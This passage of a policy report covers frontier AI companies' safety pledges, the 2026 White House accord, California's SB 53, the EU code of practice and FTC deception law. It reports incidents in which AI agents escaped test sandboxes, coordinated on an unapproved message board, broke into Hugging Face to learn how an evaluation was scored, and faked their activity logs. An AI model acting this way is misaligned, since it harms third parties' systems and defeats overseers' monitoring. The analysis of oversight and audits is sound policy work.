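Anthropic still promises to aim to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them, and in some cases outside experts must review the report. It now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals as well, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Under the April version, it can partly justify going ahead by comparing its models' risks with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's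 Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it.

OpenAI allowed for its rivals' behaviour ten months before Anthropic did. Under its framework of April 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of the risk that other developers' models already pose. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers', and make sure that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise. These conditions are real limits, but the last may not be hard to meet, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little. OpenAI weakened its pledge but did not abandon it, since it kept a halt to development among the measures for its highest threshold, Critical.

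Google DeepMind's case is more clear-cut, at least in the institute's account. One of the institute's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The April 2026 version allows outside release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For the most dangerous capabilities, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. These conditions apply to deploying a model, not to training it, and the institute could not identify who has the authority to refuse.

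Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, and the same reviewer concluded that Meta too had backslid. Meta now puts a model in its top risk category if developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. A model also qualifies if its release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned release. The word "uniquely" arguably makes this second test depend implicitly on competitors, because Meta's model would not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model already makes possible.

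### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

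Anthropic also gives more practical reasons. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous tests are not very persuasive. US politics had moved toward competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement alone. RAND calls its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

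The strength of the main argument depends on where a company stands in the race. If five rivals already sell models that can help build a weapon, a sixth company that holds its own back barely changes what an attacker can get. But if only the leading company has such a model, holding it back keeps that help from attackers until a rival catches up. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can pause for three months and still be ahead when it resumes. A long enough pause would give up the lead, and the choice is hard because no company knows exactly how far behind its rivals are. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a reason to limit how long a pause lasts, but not much of a reason to rule one out in advance, particularly for Anthropic, which has often been at or near the front.

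Critics worried mostly about the change's effect on promises in general. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harsher in the Future of Life Institute's summary of its index. He said companies used to promise to release new systems only with suitable safeguards, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

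Companies can also keep conditional promises indefinitely without stopping, for example if each of four companies promises to stop only when the other three do. The Future of Life Institute sees this problem in recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind. All three support having the option of a pause, but each made a pause depend on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

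It is also doubtful whether these changes are compatible with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for what competitors do. The companies can point to the clause that lets their approaches evolve, and Anthropic did explain its reasons publicly and at length, as that clause requires. But the clause covers how companies meet the commitments, and a promise not to develop a model "at all" if its risks stay above the threshold is hard to read as just one way of meeting them. However, a company that sets its own thresholds can always raise them, so it may never have to break the promise outright.

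### The AI Safety Index

The institute published its findings on pause pledges in July 2026, in the fourth edition of its index. Seven reviewers graded nine companies. Most were academics in computer science and AI governance, including Russell. The panel also included Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. The reviewers used evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects whistleblowers or has published a safety framework. The institute's staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

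The indicators fall into six areas, and each reviewer gave letter grades only in areas suited to their expertise. Within an area, reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each area, then averaged those scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
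| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI received a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, but missed that grade by 0.02 points this time. The best grade any company received for its plans to control AI that might match or exceed human abilities was a D+.

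The report's most widely noticed finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

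The institute's own views affect what it measures. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who opposes such a ban has reason to discount that part of the score. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

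The finding on pause pledges depends less on the institute's views, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. It is hardly disputed for Anthropic, which says that it changed its policy and explains why. For the other three companies, the finding depends more on how the reviewers read the frameworks. OpenAI still has a commitment to halt, so "weakened or voided" covers quite different cases.

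The grades for safety frameworks seem to reward detail more than firmness. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, even though a reviewer in the same edition blamed it for undermining everyone's frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published frameworks, but each got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

### Whether the frameworks bind

The best evidence that a framework can change what a company does comes from Anthropic's biological safeguards. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, and that some other companies then introduced similar ones. The claim is fairly believable, although it is the company's own account and Anthropic might have built some kind of filter anyway. The policy set a specific requirement that Anthropic had to meet before it could release a model that might have crossed the threshold. Frameworks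 also gave legislators something to copy, and some developers are now legally required to publish and follow one.

The timing of the revision suggests the opposite. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the requirements might have been impossible to meet alone. A pledge to pause is only really tested when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic changed this one before keeping it could become very expensive. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly. It says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found a quiet change of that kind much harder to spot.

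Companies have also held models back for reasons that their frameworks don't explain. In early 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic may have been following a separate document that it keeps for legal compliance, which does cover cyberattacks, or the people in charge may simply have used their own judgement.

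Anthropic still has duties under its revised policy when a model reaches a threshold. One threshold is for models that dramatically speed up AI research, which Anthropic defined in February 2026 as the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic must run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically and improve its own red-teaming until it finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It must also publish Risk Reports on the results and have at least one independent expert review them. It does not have to stop developing more powerful models while it does this work. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to show that even teams backed by leading states could not use its models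 to cause a catastrophe, but this is one of the recommendations that it has not committed to follow unilaterally.

So outsiders now depend heavily on the reports being accurate. Anthropic may remove parts of the public versions, for example to protect its intellectual property or public safety. Outside reviewers will see all or nearly all of a report and assess it publicly, but Anthropic appoints them. It promises to pick experts without major conflicts of interest. In February it judged that its current models did not yet require such a review, although it was already testing the process.

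## The White House accord of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands and using other software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

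OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and more disclosures followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta reported an incident of its own. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) earlier in the year.

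Voters were uneasy too. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reported these figures five weeks before the midterm elections.

### What Washington had asked for before

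The federal government could already examine new models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which seems to have kept to the same approach. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a pair of executive actions, probably including this one, as setting out a "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first" federal position.

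A day after the order, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules that went further. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the plan includes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the existing voluntary commitments and the companies' partnerships with the Center as building blocks. It also argues that the government can do things no private company can, because it has classified intelligence, secure computers and experts in defence against biological and nuclear weapons.

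Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had drafted a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down frontier development. Some of the companies that the White House invited to lunch on 29 September had already asked for stricter oversight than they would receive.

### One document with two names

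President Trump and six companies signed a safety agreement that day, and Trump posted it on his social media site. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball and Londono call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, because Duball and Mascellino give the same date and the same six companies, and the four points they each describe match closely, including the promise about models that hack other systems.

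The first title is a little misleading, because the accord isn't specifically about machines that surpass human intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own large models, did not sign, although both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments. xAI signed the accord but was never publicly named as a signatory of the 2023 commitments.

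### The four layers

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
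3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This provision was plainly a response to the summer's incidents.

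In most standards, the word "should" marks a recommendation and is weaker than "must" or "shall". However, Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not Congress makes them law. The accord can fairly be read as a promise by the six companies and a recommendation to other developers of frontier models.

The accord's design resembles corporate financial oversight, in which managers run financial controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside accounting firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But for companies listed on American stock exchanges, the law also requires accounting firms to follow published standards, has a regulator inspect the firms, and gives any investor access to the auditor's opinion. The accord includes none of these safeguards. Its auditor reports to the company's own board, and the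 company does not have to publish anything the auditor finds.

Nobody outside the company has a formal role in enforcement either. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump instead called the agreement "morally binding". Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

The third layer is also narrow, because the auditor judges whether a company's controls work, not whether they are good enough. For example, if a company decides to check once a month that its test environments are cut off from the internet, an auditor could truthfully report that staff had made every check, even if agents could do a great deal of damage in a month. Wheeler's objection that the companies define their own oversight applies most clearly here, because each company chooses the standards for its own audit.

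It is unclear whether the four layers would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If so, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but their superiors did not act. The fourth layer is meant to address this by giving directors reports that don't depend on the executives. But OpenAI already had a board committee that could overrule its executives on safety, and such a committee helps only if the warnings reach it and it is willing to delay a product.

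### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines until December. Trump said at the signing he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

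The force met the six companies and agreed five dates with them, which the White House published on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
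| 31 December 2026 | Announce its roadmap for technical safety controls, with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

In early December, none of the five deadlines had passed. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

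The dates still make the accord much easier to check, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline it accepted. However, the roadmap is the only item a company has to announce, so it could meet the other four without telling the public, unless the White House or a journalist asks. The last item is weaker than the rest, because a company that only tries to arrange a board meeting has arguably met it.

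The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have any standards to audit against. This could work well if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but the auditor could also end up reviewing rules it helped write.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

Two of the six companies had given outside evaluators access before the White House set any dates. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

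OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. As written, these terms give OpenAI more control than Anthropic has over METR, because a company can treat much of what happens inside it as confidential.

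METR's first results from Anthropic show why the power to redact matters. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

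Still, METR was able to criticize Anthropic publicly, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, so METR's work may not have been the cause. But outsiders could at least compare Anthropic's account with one it had not written.

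Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps name one of these organisations as their auditor under the accord, though the work is not quite the same. METR studied a research question about the pace of progress at Anthropic, while the accord's auditor has to test whether each of a company's controls works. METR would also be working at two direct competitors, which could help it spot when one lags behind the other but would require it to guard both companies' secrets.

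### When a company picks its own auditor

Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company can also look for a lenient auditor, or end up with one without anyone being dishonest. If three evaluators bid and one proposes a shorter list of tests, that bid will probably be the cheapest and least disruptive, and executives can choose it for those reasons alone.

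Evaluators who take no fee can face similar pressure, because they depend on the company for access. A nonprofit that publishes a harsh report might find it harder to get access to the next model. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports removes one way of applying that pressure, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission for access.

The independent board committee could reduce the conflict if it chose the auditor and the executives had no say. The committee's independence would vary by company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board. The common fund that the Brennan Center proposed for the earlier pledges would go further, since an auditor paid from it would not depend on any one company for its income. A body that set shared audit standards would also make it harder for companies to shop around for an easy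 audit.

### Arguments over self-policing

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and presented it as proof that the industry could police itself. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord an innovative solution, though he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

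Supporters can argue that legislation is too slow for this technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". A law that listed specific tests for specific models could well be out of date before it took effect. The argument is weaker against a law that copied the accord, because a requirement to hire an auditor and report to the board does not become outdated when models improve. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

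Trump also defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody from outside to "get into these models." This is hard to reconcile with the document he had just signed, because the third layer depends on outsiders doing that. METR's work suggests that they can if a company gives them enough access.

The companies' leaders were more cautious than the president. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing they would ever do. Basu reports that Amodei also called it a start. Amodei added that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

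Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought self-policing was the wrong approach. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions could reduce the risks. The accord does little about the race, because a company that finds a serious fault shortly before a rival's launch still loses business if it delays its own release, and the other five companies have not promised to delay theirs.

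The accord names no enforcer, so most of the pressure to keep the promises will have to come from the White House. The White House has some influence because the companies want its goodwill on matters such as new data centres, but the companies have influence too. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal election records cited by The Straits Times. Nothing suggests that this affected the accord, but an administration that depends on such donors would find it awkward to discipline them.

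### Easier to check than the 2023 commitments?

Outsiders can check the accord more easily than the 2023 commitments in one respect. The earlier promises had no dates and were often vague. Checking whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December requires far less interpretation.

In another respect, the accord is harder to check. Outsiders could read and score the reports that companies promised to publish in 2023, but most of what the 2026 accord produces will go to a company's board. Outsiders may learn that Google has an auditor without learning what the auditor found. They should find it somewhat easier to confirm that the board committees exist, at least at Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, because listed companies disclose who sits on their committees.

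The accord covers the danger that a model causes harm before its release, which the 2023 text largely missed. The red-teaming promise in that text was mainly about finding a model's faults before the public could use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during an internal company test. The accord's controls run throughout training and deployment, so they have a better chance of catching that kind of failure if companies also apply them to test environments.

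The accord may also have to work without legal support for longer than the 2023 pledges. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation alongside those pledges, whereas Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

It will also be hard to tell how much the accord changes. Anthropic announced METR's access two weeks after the signing, and OpenAI announced its evaluators about a month later. Either company might have been responding to the accord, but the break-in and the bad publicity that followed gave both a strong reason to act anyway. The accord may make more difference at xAI, which received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer. Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison, which Wang and colleagues did not have for the 2023 commitments. If both hire outside auditors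 early in 2027 without having signed the accord, it probably deserves less credit for the outside audits at the six companies that signed.

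## How pledges became legal duties in California and the European Union

California and the European Union both now have binding rules for frontier developers, so they offer some evidence on two claims about voluntary commitments. Supporters see the commitments as drafts of later law, which would lead us to expect laws that copy earlier pledges and cover companies that never signed one. Critics fear that the commitments give legislators an excuse to wait, in which case we would expect opponents of a bill to cite the pledges as a reason to reject it.

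### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text archived by AGORA, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should be. An analysis of the bill for the California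 Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks.

Most of the duties have a recognisable ancestor:

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest earlier pledge |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Seoul commitments |
| Publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days | Seoul commitments, which set no deadline |
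| Describe how the company protects unreleased model weights | 2023 commitments, which promised the protection itself |
| Publish a report with each new model on its uses, its assessed risks and the role of outside evaluators | 2023 commitments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly summarise any assessments of risks from internal use | 2023 commitments, but only as a promise to work toward sharing information |

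SB 53 leaves out the most demanding Seoul promise, to halt work on a model that is too dangerous. A company has to stop only if its own framework says it will.

The California legislature acknowledged that the law built on companies' voluntary practices. It wrote in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. This is close to what supporters of pledges predict. The law also applies to any company above the two thresholds, whether or not it made the Seoul commitments.

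According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement about it or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

California could have had a stricter law sooner, but in September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight members of Congress had written to Newsom calling the dangers behind the bill "hypothetical". According to another analysis for the California Assembly, a draft of SB 53 also required outsiders to check each year whether developers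 followed their own safety rules, but the final version dropped these audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry.

Critics of pledges can point to the delay, but the members of Congress argued that the danger was unproven, not that the companies were already managing it. The pledges probably affected the law's content more than its timing. Most of the requirements that survived were things leading companies had already said they would do, while most of those dropped were not. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

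### The first disputes over compliance

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

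OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on proxies. It said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

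OpenAI did apply other protections, including automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced features, according to Fortune (2026). So the dispute is over one set of safeguards and a few words that OpenAI wrote and could have clarified before the release. A legal duty to follow the framework adds very little if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour when a decision depends on it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

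At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that it do so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries.

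In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation, published after the hearing, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case that they were deceptive much stronger, though the condition about catastrophic risk must still be met. The emergency office still told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable.

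The public therefore learned about the largest known incident of this kind because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. People might not have learned much from a mandatory report either, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year, starting in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

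After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

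Some legislators from states with frontier AI laws went back to asking for a pledge. In early September, Wiener and two colleagues from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pledge can therefore also follow a law, when the law turns out to have a gap and amending it would take months.

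### The European code of practice

The European Union wrote the duties into law first and then used a voluntary code to fill in the details. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and, since 2 August 2025, has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold.

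Voluntary promises nearly replaced these duties. In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. This is the clearest example in either jurisdiction of governments proposing self-regulation as a substitute for law. But the deal that negotiators reached the next month included binding rules for general-purpose models.

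The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, assess each model against it before release, send the results to the Commission's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. These commitments closely resemble the Seoul commitments, but they are far more detailed and the documents go to a public authority.

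Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Others have to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. The companies that signed in full include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

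Meta's refusal matters much less than it would for an ordinary pledge, because the Act binds Meta anyway. Mistral signed the code without having published the framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires it to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, but companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce risk. Mistral could therefore comply while showing the public little.

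For the first year the Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

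The code also calls for incident reports in cases that California's law does not cover. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description fairly well, although it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that its developer has not yet put on the European market.

### Promises and the law on deception

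A company's promise can become legally enforceable even where no AI law exists. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

Privacy policies show how breaking a voluntary promise can lead to a binding order. No general federal law required companies to have a privacy policy, but the FTC took action against companies that published one and then broke it. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The settlement put the company under a formal order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

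A similar case about AI safety would work best against a specific statement of fact. A company would fairly clearly be deceiving customers if it told them that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments while knowing that those environments leak. A promise to "commit generally" to protecting privacy is too vague to be clearly false. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is also in a better position than one that quietly breaks it. The FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which would be difficult because few of them have read the Seoul commitments.

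State attorneys general have similar powers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT while disregarding safety warnings.

The FTC itself began looking at frontier developers in 2026. Walker reported on its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in Axios at the end of September (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents, Curi reported in Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Axios' source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer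 protection law. With both marketing and incident records, investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what happened, which is how they would build a deception case. The FTC has not accused either company of anything.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares.

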